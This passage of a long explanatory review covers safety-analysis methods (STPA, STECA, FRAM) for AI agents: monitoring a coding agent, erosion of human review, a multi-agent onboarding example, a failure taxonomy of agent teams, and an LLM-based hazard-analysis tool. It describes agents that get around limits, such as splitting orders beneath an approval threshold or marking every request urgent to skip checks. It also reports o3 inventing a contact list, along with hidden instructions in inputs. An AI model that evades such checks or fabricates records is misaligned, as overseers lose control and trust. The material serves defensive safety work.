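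A related constraint requires the overseers' delay to be "shorter than" the agent's operational velocity, but a time can't be compared with a speed. A testable version would require that overseers have time to detect each safety-relevant action and step in before its effects become irreversible. The permitted delay would then depend on the action. Thirty minutes may be fine for a change to a test file but far too long for a change to access rights.

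### How ordinary variation adds up

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, starts with normal work instead of unsafe commands. People and machines never do a job exactly the same way twice, and most of the variation is harmless. Analysts using FRAM ask what happens when several acceptable variations coincide.

Carlucci and colleagues divided the work into six functions and described each by up to six aspects: its input, its output, what must be true before it starts, the resources it uses, what controls it and how much time it has. Two functions are coupled when the output of one becomes any aspect of the other except its output.

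| Function | Who or what performs it | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| F1: Develop software with the agent | Software engineer | Tasks, approvals and proposed changes |
| F2: Write and run code | Agent | Code, an explanation of it, and logs |
| F3: Add changes to the codebase | Automated tests, human reviewers and release software | New shared code |
| F4: Monitor the agent | Monitoring software and human reviewers | A risk score |
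| B1: Provide infrastructure | Platform engineers | Computing power, network access and logging |
| B2: Set policies and permissions | Safety team, leadership and security staff | Review rules, permissions and alert thresholds |

The first four vary from task to task, while the last two form the background. The variations combine in F3, where a reviewer accepts or rejects a change based on the engineer's proposal, the agent's explanation, the review rules and the risk score. But the monitoring runs separately, so the score may arrive after the reviewer has approved the change. A late score can still help the company find a problem, but it can't keep the problem out of the codebase.

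The analysis describes four patterns. One of them, "correlated control drift", begins with the policies, which affect all the other safeguards. Over several months, staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything and leave the review rules unchanged while the agent writes more code. Each decision is sensible, but they all respond to the same pressures, and together they reduce the margin of safety.

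A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose the engineer, the reviewer and the monitoring each miss 10% of harmful changes, independently of one another. All three miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one harmful change in 1,000. If each safeguard slips until it misses 20%, the result is 0.2³ = 0.008, or eight in 1,000. Each safeguard has become twice as likely to miss a problem, and the company is eight times as likely to let one through. The real figure could be worse, because safeguards that share blind spots are not independent.

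A growing workload can cause this without any change to the rules. If reviewers have 20 hours a day between them and receive 100 proposed changes, they can spend 12 minutes on each. If the agent's output grows to 400 changes a day, they can spend only three. The company still complies with its rule that a person must review every change.

In the second pattern, the company replaces the model and the safeguards immediately become outdated. This is the FRAM counterpart of H-4, and it results more from one sudden change than from variations adding up. OpenAI has described a real version of this problem. Many of its safety controls dealt with individual actions, but once models worked on their own for hours or days, it had to judge the whole sequence of actions.

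"Codebase saturation" happens more slowly. The agent reads existing code before it writes more, so its own changes become input to later tasks. It also writes tests and documentation, so if it has a consistent bias, such as treating a certain kind of check as unnecessary, that bias gradually becomes part of the standard reviewers use to judge later work. An outside reference, such as tests that only people maintain, might slow this down.

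In the remaining pattern, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before the code may check whether the code does what the agent describes, but not whether it is a good idea. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this can happen even to careful reviewers with plenty of time. They did not test this, but a company easily could by giving only some reviewers the explanation and comparing how many planted errors each group finds.

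The researchers developed and then discarded two other patterns. One, in which information left the company as a side effect of the agent's work, was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other, about the gradual decay of the control software, turned out to be a matter of ordinary software quality management. Reporting these patterns was helpful because a method that produced a plausible danger from every starting point would be hard to trust.

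FRAM fits this case imperfectly. Analysts normally watch people at work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents. They also had to set aside the method's assumption that machines behave consistently, because language models don't. FRAM further assumes that everyone involved is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so the analysis wouldn't cover an agent that deliberately worked against its safeguards. None of the four patterns depends on such an agent, which makes them relevant even to a company that trusts its model.

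All three methods also depend on judgement. The researchers acknowledge that other analysts could read the same documents and draw a different boundary or find different hazards. They recommend using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, so that each analysis can build on the one before. However, they ran the three in parallel and have not tested that order.

### What companies would have to disclose

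The gaps that STECA and STPA reveal are mostly structural, and a company could fill many of them with a better description that states which role can pause a model, who maintains the list of permitted commands and what feedback that person receives. But a description cannot show later drift, such as reviewers becoming less careful in the months after it was written.

Carlucci and colleagues therefore want companies to report measurements at regular intervals. These would include:

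- how much of the agents' activity the monitoring covers
- the time between an alert and an intervention
- the volume of agent-written changes compared with reviewers' capacity, and the quality of a sample of reviews
- the number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandbox rules

The fictional reviewers with three minutes per change would show up in the third measurement, even though the company's written policy stayed the same. The second measurement would be more useful if companies stated when they start and stop timing. Otherwise, one company could report 35 seconds and another 30 minutes even though their agents had run unchecked for equally long.

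Publishing everything could help attackers, so the researchers propose two levels of disclosure. The public would see totals or redacted figures, and a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contractor, would see the full data in confidence. The public would then have to trust the auditor's judgement on the measurements that matter most.

Current law requires some of the structural information. According to the paper, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of those models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also produce quarterly summaries of that risk, protect whistleblowers and report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. These reporting deadlines do not limit how long a company may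 take to stop an agent.

OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework voluntarily, but the EU's AI Act now requires leading developers to have a safety policy of this kind, according to Fortune. OpenAI maintains a second document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains that the two overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently, and that together they describe the company's practices. Anyone repeating the STECA analysis for OpenAI would have to read both, since a responsibility missing from one might appear in the other.

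Carlucci and colleagues conclude that current regulation does not generally require the operational measurements. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI regards this as a long-term goal. The proposal concerns training, so adopting it would not by itself show whether the people reviewing a coding agent's work had fallen behind.

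## Human resources, IT and payroll agents working together

The coding agent in Carlucci and colleagues' fictional company takes its orders from people, but in a team of agents, some orders come from other agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human resources (HR) agent that processes new employees and must coordinate with IT agents that set up access and finance agents that set up pay. The researchers work at the Gradient Institute in Australia, and the Australian government supported their report.

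Gradient's example is one sentence long, and published STPA analyses of teams of language-model agents are hard to find. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* comes close but examines a single tool. The control structure and unsafe control actions below are therefore a new illustration of the method, not Gradient's work, and nobody has checked them against a working system.

Such systems still seem to be rare. For a follow-up report, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted people from insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups. They had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions, although they list a ServiceNow product in which one agent coordinates others across departments.

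### Building the control structure

Suppose Priya has worked for a company as a contractor until 31 May and joins it as an accountant on 1 June, on a salary of €48,000. The analysis might start with two losses:

- L-1: The company leaks confidential information.
- L-2: The company or an employee loses money.

Three hazards can lead to them:

- H-1: Someone has access that their job does not require [L-1].
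- H-2: An employee who has started work lacks pay or necessary access [L-2].
- H-3: The payroll system holds the wrong salary [L-2].

The control structure is easiest to draw from the bottom, starting with the systems the agents change. Only the IT agent can change the identity system, which holds accounts and permissions, and only the payroll agent can change the payroll system. The HR agent maintains the employee record, which the other two agents can read.

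The next arrows connect the agents. The HR agent tells the IT agent to open an account and tells the payroll agent to start paying a salary. The payroll agent can tell the IT agent to suspend an account when someone's contract ends. The IT agent has rules of its own and may refuse, but if it acts on nearly all of these messages, they work as commands rather than requests, and analysts should examine them in step three.

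People go in last. Each department's manager writes its agent's instructions, sets its permissions and reads its log.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Department managers | Instructions and permissions for their own agent | That agent's log |
| HR agent | Open an account, start a salary, update the employee record | Replies from the other agents |
| Payroll agent | Suspend an account, set a salary | Employee record, payroll system |
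| IT agent | Grant or remove access | Employee record, identity system |

In the table, each manager can find out whether one agent did its part, but nobody receives a report on whether Priya can work and will be paid. Reid and colleagues' follow-up lists a similar weakness, the "task verification gap", in which a company checks each agent's work but not the overall result.

### Unsafe control actions between agents

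Four unsafe control actions show how the agents could cause a hazard together even if each follows its instructions.

| Unsafe control action | How it could happen | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1: The payroll agent tells the IT agent to suspend an account when its owner is still working for the company | Priya's contract as a contractor has ended, and the payroll agent does not take her new job into account | H-2 |
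| UCA-2: The HR agent does not tell the payroll agent to start a salary when an employee has started work | The HR agent has updated the record and assumes that the payroll agent will notice, while the payroll agent waits for a message | H-2 |
| UCA-3: The IT agent grants access to everyone's salaries when no manager has approved it | The HR agent writes that Priya "is approved", meaning only that a manager approved the hire | H-1 |
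| UCA-4: The payroll agent sets a salary when it differs from the signed contract | The HR agent has misread €48,000 as €84,000, and the other agents repeat the figure | H-3 |

**Conflicting commands.** In UCA-1, the IT agent receives one order to open Priya's account and another to suspend it. If it obeys whichever arrives last, the result depends on timing. Ordinary software has the same weakness. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which several agents write to one shared slot at the same time, with no rule for combining what they write, so one result silently overwrites another. The company could let only the HR agent order a suspension, or have the IT agent pass contradictory orders to a person.

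To prevent misunderstandings, Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot's message omits the departure airport, so the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong city. With a form, the empty airport field would have made the booking agent stop and request the missing information.

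A form would not prevent UCA-2, because in that case the HR agent never sends a message. The company would need a rule that a hire stays open until the payroll agent confirms the salary, and a program that alerts the finance manager if no confirmation has arrived by a few days before payday.

**Approval passed on without checking.** UCA-3 is an example of what security engineers call a confused deputy. An agent that lacks a permission asks one that has it, and the second agent treats the request as authorised. A form could even make this worse, because a field that reads "approved: yes" looks more reliable than a sentence. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action and giving each agent in a chain only the permissions its task needs. In Priya's case, the identity system could look up whether a manager had approved access to the salary files specifically.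 Like the refund check in the online shop, this would work whatever the agents assumed.

**An error that several agents repeat**
In UCA-4, the payroll agent might notice that the salary is high and ask the other two agents. Both would confirm €84,000 because both read the HR agent's record. If each agent independently misread one contract in 20, all three would misread the same contract only once in 8,000, but if two of them copy the third, the chance of a shared error is one in 20.

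Having every agent read the contract would help, but less than this calculation suggests, because models often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Discussion can also make matters worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a run in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

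An error can become harder to correct once it is in a shared file. The follow-up report describes an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file named after it. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Using models from different developers was not enough to prevent the error, but a label showing who had created the file, and from what evidence, might have prevented it.

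### Gradient's six failure modes

STPA works back from losses, whereas Gradient starts with ways that groups of agents are known or expected to fail. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report describes six of these failure modes, with an invented example of each.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Gradient's example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent makes a mistake and the others build on it | A forecasting agent reads 10,500 units as 105,000, and other agents order materials, reschedule the factory and book lorries |
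| Inter-agent communication failures | Agents lose or misread information | A power-grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", and a communications agent tells residents to use power normally, which causes another blackout |
| Monoculture collapse | Similar models fail on the same input | Five fraud-detection agents built on one model all miss the same scheme |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors | A panel of marketing agents adopts the first confident proposal |
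| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what others know or will do | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises prices and ends the surge |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents pursue goals that conflict | A stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999 to avoid an approval limit set by a cash-flow agent |

The first five help explain the four unsafe control actions. For example, deficient theory of mind could cause UCA-2, because each agent wrongly predicts what the other will do. Mixed motives could create a danger that the four entries don't cover. If the company judges the HR agent by how quickly new employees can start, the agent might mark every request as urgent to get around the IT agent's checks. Analysts could use Gradient's list this way when they look for causes in step four.

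Both approaches hold that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe or, as Gradient puts it, that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

Gradient's 2025 report helps a company identify failures and estimate how likely they are, but leaves the company to judge their severity and choose remedies. STPA does not estimate likelihood, and it produces design constraints. STPA also covers the managers above the agents, while Gradient's report concentrates on interactions between agents. Gradient's follow-up proposes remedies, but organises them around risk factors and failure modes instead of a control structure.

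A company could sensibly use STPA to learn that a missed handover to payroll matters, and Gradient's methods to help find out how often one happens.

### Testing the team in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing, each of which exposes the company to a little more risk:

1. Simulation: the real agents process invented employees in a simplified environment.
2. Sandbox: they work with realistic copies of the company's systems, cut off from the real ones.
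3. Pilot: they handle real hires on a small scale, perhaps in one office, with extra human supervision.
4. Full deployment: the company monitors for known problems and gives staff a way to report new ones.

If the results of one stage disagree with those of the stage before, the company should find out why before continuing. The agents should have the same models, instructions and tools in simulation as in use, because a small change in wording can alter how the group behaves.

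A simulation may still make the system look too reliable. Gradient suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor that reflects how much the simulation leaves out. If four of 1,000 simulated hires never reached payroll, the failure rate would be 0.4%. With a safety factor of five, the company would plan for 2%, or one missed salary in every 50 hires. Gradient does not specify the factor, so the result depends heavily on judgement.

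Rare failures may not appear in a simulation. If the agents miss one handover in 500, there is a 67% chance that 200 simulated hires will include no missed handovers. Gradient therefore advises testers to disrupt the simulation deliberately, for example by withholding information or adding a faulty agent. Testers could base these disruptions on the unsafe control actions, such as by deleting the HR agent's message to payroll or ending Priya's old contract on the day her new one begins.

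If supervisors keep noticing and correcting missed handovers during a pilot, the agents may seem to coordinate well until the company removes the extra supervision.

### What goes wrong in recorded runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines seven open-source multi-agent systems, mostly on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7% across the systems. The paper's Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) divides the failures into 14 modes in three categories.

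To develop it, six experts closely read about 150 traces, which are full records of a run. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on this. Three people then labelled 15 traces in rounds of five, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

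A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. When people applied the finished taxonomy to two further systems, their agreement score was 0.79.

OpenAI's o1 model labelled all 1,642 traces. It agreed with human labels on 94% of decisions, but its kappa was 0.77. Kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which was about 74% here because most failure modes are absent from most runs. The model found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and about 17% of the failures it reported were wrong. The published dataset, *MAD*, includes labels from three people for only 19 traces, so the frequencies below come mainly from o1's labels.

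The last column is a new classification in STPA terms. "Command" means that an agent did the wrong thing or failed to do the right thing. "Feedback" means that an agent did not seek, share or check information properly. "Process model" means that an agent lost track of the situation.

| MAST category | Failure mode | Share of failures | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% | Command |
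| System design | Disobeys its role | 1.5% | Command |
| System design | Repeats a completed step | 15.7% | Command |
| System design | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% | Process model |
| System design | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% | Process model |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | Process model |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Does not ask for clarification | 6.8% | Feedback |
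| Inter-agent misalignment | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% | Command |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Withholds information | 0.85% | Feedback |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Process model |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Command |
| Task verification | Ends the task too early | 6.2% | Command |
| Task verification | Checks the result incompletely or not at all | 8.2% | Feedback |
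| Task verification | Checks the result incorrectly | 9.1% | Feedback |

On this classification, command faults make up 56% of the failures, feedback faults 25% and process-model faults 19%. These shares depend on how ambiguous failures are classified, because a trace shows what an agent did more clearly than why. An agent may repeat a step because it does not know the step is complete, as in the double refund. If repeated steps count as process-model faults, command faults fall to 40% and process-model faults rise to 35%. STPA avoids this ambiguity by analyzing commands and their causes in separate steps.

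Two experiments support the view that a team's design matters as well as its model. In ChatDev, which imitates a software company, an agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%, and checking the finished program against the original task raised it by 15.6%. Both experiments kept the same underlying model. In STPA terms, the first change clarified authority and the second added missing feedback. Many tasks still failed, but the models date from the period of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current systems may fail less often and in different ways.

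MAST's frequencies are also a poor guide to the onboarding case. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems MAST was based on shared a workspace and a coordinating program. Repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations make up about a fifth of the failures in the table. The paper argues that these do not arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own context, as departmental agents probably would. Other problems appear instead, such as an agent never discovering what another can do.

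MAST defines failure as not completing the task. If the IT agent opened Priya's account on time but also gave her everyone's salary data, the run could count as a success.

### When agents change who commands whom

The onboarding diagram depends on the analysts knowing who commands whom, and they may not always know. The HR and payroll agents might negotiate a start date, with neither in charge. The IT agent might create a new agent and delegate the laptop order to it. In a decentralised team like the one Gradient describes for departmental agents, the agents may have to discover one another while working, so some control relationships would not yet exist when the analysts drew the diagram.

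STPA's users have already taken it some way beyond single systems with a fixed hierarchy, which partly answers critics who might object that it suits only those. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) used it on vehicles that drive cooperatively and may come from different companies. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) extended it to systems that change themselves while running.

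The most relevant work concerns teams. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory*, describe how team members establish roles, change who has authority, coordinate and help one another complete control loops. Their framework provides the basis for an extension called STPA-Teaming, which examines combinations of commands from several controllers. It looks for four kinds of problem, which could arise in Priya's case as follows:

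- Gap: neither the HR agent nor the payroll agent starts her salary.
- Overlap: the HR and payroll agents both give orders about her account.
- Transfer: her bank details change while the HR agent is handing her case to the payroll agent, and each leaves the correction to the other.
- Mismatch: the IT agent is responsible for access but lets the HR agent decide who gets it.

These cover the first three unsafe control actions well. They fit UCA-4 less well, because the agents' commands do not conflict and the fault is in the record the agents share. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, STPA-Teaming found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. That is encouraging, but designers usually define the roles in an aircraft team in advance, while language-model agents can change theirs with a few sentences.

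Analysts can deal with part of this by treating delegation and the creation of agents as control actions. Suppose the company withdraws Priya's job offer and stops the IT agent, but the agent it created keeps ordering equipment and opening accounts. The unsafe control action would be "The IT agent does not stop the agents it created when the company stops it". Reid and colleagues suggest passing every shutdown order down the chain and giving each agent a time limit in case the order does not arrive. Analysts could add the constraint that no agent may give another more authority than it has itself. These rules apply to agents that do not yet exist, so analysts do not have to draw each one beforehand.

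A company can also keep the structure fixed. One coordinating agent could direct the other three and check that every hire is complete. Reid and colleagues consider centrally coordinated teams less prone than departmental ones to conformity bias, deficient theory of mind and mixed motives. But the coordinator's mistakes affect the whole team, and the other agents may see too little of the task to notice them.

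If developers write the order of a workflow's steps into a program, software can check part of its structure. Chen and colleagues collected 783 design faults from bug reports on 13 tools for building such workflows. They describe a real system that ran up a $47,000 bill because two agents kept passing work back and forth with no way to finish. Their analyser, APSIS, can find that kind of loop before the program runs. On a set of 135 faulty workflows, it found 84% of the faults, and 91% of its warnings were correct. It also found 36 previously unknown faults in real workflows.

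Only about a quarter of the 783 faults were visible from the connections between steps. The rest depended on how the steps behaved, for example, on what happened when two agents wrote to the same place. A control diagram with correct arrows could miss these faults too, unless the analysts also asked what each agent did with the messages it received. APSIS also requires developers to fix the connections in advance, so it could not check a team of agents that decide whom to contact as they work.

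## A hazard-analysis tool built on a language model

A full STPA can have hundreds of entries, and some engineers now use language models to draft them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, published in July 2026, describes such a tool and applies STPA to it. Like the online shop's refund agent, the tool is a language model surrounded by ordinary software and people. It controls no machinery, but if it misses a hazard in a car's brakes, engineers who rely on its report may miss it too.

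Others had already raised this question, although the paper presents it as one that researchers had skipped. Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, drew a control structure in which an engineer supervises ChatGPT. In one unsafe control action, the engineer accepts a wrong or incomplete analysis, perhaps because the output includes a confident claim to have avoided the common mistakes. *Is my STPA tool safe?* (2025) applies STPA to another analysis tool and identifies 67 unsafe control actions for the tool's architecture and 102 for the way people use it. The 2026 paper adds experiments on a working tool built around a language model.

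### Five controllers

An engineer gives the tool a short description of a system, such as an automatic emergency brake, and a list of its possible commands. The language model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. An ordinary program then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies, so it can't silently skip one. The program also creates a slot for a constraint on each unsafe control action.

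The tool has five controllers:

| Controller | What it does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Writes the losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints | The system description and its instructions |
| Validators | Flag errors in the finished analysis, such as a vague constraint | The text of the analysis |
| Voting arrangement | Compares analyses by several models and reports where they agree | Each model's analysis |
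| Export gate | Releases or blocks the PDF and the emailed report | The validators' results |
| On-call engineer | Revises entries and can override the gate | The analysis, the errors and the voting report |

The voting arrangement gives no orders in the usual sense, but its report influences which entries the engineer checks.

### From hazards to checks in the code

Claude Opus 4.8's analysis of the tool listed 13 losses, 15 hazards and 156 unsafe control actions. Five of the hazards appear below in simpler words, and the wording of the losses is illustrative.

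| Hazard | State of the tool | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| H-7 | Confidential details are in a log, an email or a request to the model's supplier | A company's secrets leak |
| H-8 | Instructions hidden in the system description are influencing the analysis | Someone is hurt because engineers relied on a faulty analysis |
| H-10 | The voting report misstates how far the models agree | The same |
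| H-11 | An analysis that failed its checks, or never had them, is in circulation as if it had passed | The same |
| H-12 | The analysis cites a safety standard that does not exist or does not apply | The same |

Releasing an analysis that has not passed validation is an unsafe control action by the export gate, and it leads to H-11. The constraint requires the gate to wait for the validators to run and record their results. In the code, the gate blocks the PDF and the email until there are no errors or the engineer records a reason for overriding it.

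The tool still saves the analysis as an ordinary text file, because the engineer needs to see the errors to fix them. But the engineer could send that file to a colleague, and the gate would not stop it. A prominent warning in the file would help.

The gate also depends on what the validators can check. They might reject "the brake must respond quickly" as too vague and accept "the brake must respond within 200 milliseconds", even if the car needs a response within 100. Tan (2026) explains in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that a program can check a rule correctly even if the rule is wrong. In Tan's case study, an AI-written design for part of an aircraft wing passed all 23 automatic checks. Some of the later stress results also looked good but lacked sufficient evidence, so the procedure referred them to an engineer to judge.

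**The voting arrangement.** An unsafe control action leading to H-10 is that the voting arrangement reports a disagreement when two models have made the same finding in different words. The constraint is to match findings by meaning. However, the tool matches them by the words they share, after removing common words such as "the". Suppose one model writes "The controller applies the brakes when the road is clear" and another writes "The system starts braking on a clear road". They share two of eight distinct words, so their score is

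2 / 8 = 0.25

The tool requires more than 0.4, so it treats them as different findings. In the paper's tests, this method matched 22% of unsafe control actions, while software that compares the meaning of whole sentences matched 75%, which the researchers treat as an upper limit. Even so, the tool seems to fall well short of its own constraint, and an engineer could waste a lot of time on disagreements that are only differences in wording.

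The unsafe control action for H-12 is that the language model cites a standard that does not exist. The model's instructions forbid this, and a validator compares each citation with a list of real standards. In the tool's analysis of itself, 118 of the 156 constraints cited a verified reference and the other 38 cited nothing. The validator can catch an invented standard, but an engineer still has to check whether a real standard supports the constraint.

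### Twenty-one principles for the output, eight for the machinery

The researchers turned constraints like these into 29 principles, which they call a constitution. Twenty-one of them, the "Tool Principles", govern what the model writes. For example, they require it to consider all four kinds of unsafe action, name who is responsible for each constraint, state what it may have missed and invite the engineer to challenge its findings. The tool includes these principles in the model's instructions.

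Eight validators check the finished text against nine of these principles. Other principles are harder to check this way. For example, the model should look for hazards that arise from interactions between components, which is the main reason to use STPA, but a program cannot easily determine whether it has done this well.

The eight "Meta-Safety Principles" govern the machinery around the model, and each corresponds to a place in the code.

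| Principle | Where the code applies it |
|---|---|
| Log every call to the model | A file that gains one line per call |
| Record the inputs and settings of each run | A run record |
| Record the exact model and version | A field in the run record |
| Avoid storing sensitive text | Logs that by default hold only a digital fingerprint of each message |
| Record which principles were in force | A fingerprint of the principles in the run record |
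| Match findings by meaning when models vote | The matching program |
| Release nothing before validation | The export gate |
| Treat the system description as data, not as instructions | The handling of inputs |

An automated test confirms that each of the eight principles points to code that exists, but it does not show that the code works, as the voting arrangement illustrates.

### What the experiments found

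To find out whether models would arrive at the same principles, the researchers had pairs of models analyse several systems. A program then searched the hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints for words and phrases associated with each principle. The table counts a principle if either model's analysis contained it.

| System analysed | Models | Tool Principles found (of 21) | Meta-Safety Principles found (of 8) |
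|---|---|---|---|
| The tool itself | Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |
| The tool itself | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 | 3 |
| An assistant that reviews code | Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 8 |
| A car brake, a medical pump and a drone's landing system | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 5 to 7 | 0 |

A separate experiment tested whether the principles change what a model writes. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as invented citations or overconfident conclusions. They ran each request three times under five sets of instructions and scored the 300 responses from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (safe). The Tool Principles raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 and the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80%. General principles that Anthropic had published for Claude in 2023 made almost no difference.

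Adding the eight Meta-Safety Principles to the instructions had no significant effect either. The researchers had expected this, because those principles concern logs, records and the export gate, which a single written response doesn't use. For the same reason, it makes sense to put the principles in code.

The experiments provide much less evidence about whether the tool finds the right hazards. On the three hardware systems, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an average of 183 unsafe control actions and GPT-4o wrote 45, but no expert judged which list was better. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had earlier tested ChatGPT and Gemini on STPA without human help and found that neither used systems thinking, though current models may well do better.

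Filling every slot doesn't guarantee a sensible analysis. Claude Opus 4.8 produced 156 unsafe control actions, one for each of the four slots for 39 commands, and marked no slot "not applicable". It therefore found a way for every command to stop too soon or last too long, which is suspicious because many of the tool's commands, such as exporting a report, are one-off. Conversely, when DeepSeek-V3 gave cut-off answers for eight slots, the program recorded them as "not applicable". The log records the cut-offs, but an engineer who read only the report might take these entries for considered judgements. A label such as "no answer" would be safer.

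### Can the tool check itself?

The researchers describe the principles as derived from the tool's analysis, not simply asserted. But when the Claude models analysed the tool, their instructions already contained all 29 principles. Seven of the eight Meta-Safety Principles specify an unsafe control action for the model to write, such as a run that nobody can reproduce. Finding all eight principles in the output may therefore show little more than that the models followed their instructions.

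The researchers reply that the search program reads only the finished text and applies the same fixed rules to every model. They also point to the hardware systems, where the models had the same instructions and the program found none of the eight principles. This shows that the models don't copy the principles into every analysis, but they may still use them where the principles fit. For example, a principle about recording the model's version makes sense for an AI tool but not for a brake.

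Their best evidence comes from three runs without any principles, in which the GPT-4o pair found an average of 4.7 of the eight, compared with 3.0 when it had all 29 in its instructions. Models can apparently identify several of these dangers without being told about them. However, the tool's description already mentioned some of the safeguards, such as its log of calls. And when GPT-4o judged one set of these analyses, it accepted only two of the six principles that the search program had found in the run without instructions. A more convincing test would be to rerun the Claude pair on the code-review assistant without the principles, because that tool's description never mentions logs, model versions or hidden instructions.

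The researchers also describe the derivation as a loop. If *C* is the current set of principles and Φ(*C*) is the set that the tool's analysis of itself produces, the next set is

*C* ∪ Φ(*C*)

The loop ends when the analysis adds nothing new. The researchers observed this in their runs but did not prove that it must happen. Even if it always did, the list could still be incomplete, because running the loop again will not reveal a danger that the models consistently overlook. The loop also never removes a principle, so a bad one would stay.

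### Checks from outside the tool

A second model offers some independence, but probably not much if both come from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. In tests on medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

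In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested this more directly by planting 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by a Claude model. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other company's best model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study is small, and Song could not verify all of its records. Still, it suggests that pairing Claude Opus with a strong model from another company would be a better check than pairing it with Claude Sonnet, though the mixed pair in the study still missed more than 40% of the errors.

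The on-call engineer is also less independent than the control structure suggests, because the engineer starts from the model's draft. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that a draft narrows what reviewers look for, takes up time they could spend searching for other hazards, makes them doubt findings the model did not make, and encourages managers to shorten deadlines. Siddique illustrates this with a model that finds 65% of hazards and an engineer who finds 85% working alone. With invented values for the four effects, the engineer's chance of finding a hazard that the model missed falls to

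0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.09

Together they find

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09 ≈ 0.68

or 68% of the hazards, fewer than the engineer alone. Nobody has measured these effects in safety work, so the size of the drop is speculative. The remedy is cheap, though. The engineer could write a first list before seeing the model's and then use the tool to look for gaps.

An outside audit would provide a stronger check. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a US government-funded project against an industry standard for STPA published in March 2025. The auditors examined the project's documents and interviewed its staff. Of 70 items, 57 scored zero. The team had used STPA's terms without doing most of the work the standard requires, which a program that searches for keywords could easily miss.

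The researchers acknowledge that no practising safety engineer has independently scored the tool's analyses, and they rightly consider such scoring the most important validation still missing. So far, the experiments show that the tool can produce orderly analyses and follow many of its own rules, but they do not show that engineers would miss fewer hazards by using it.

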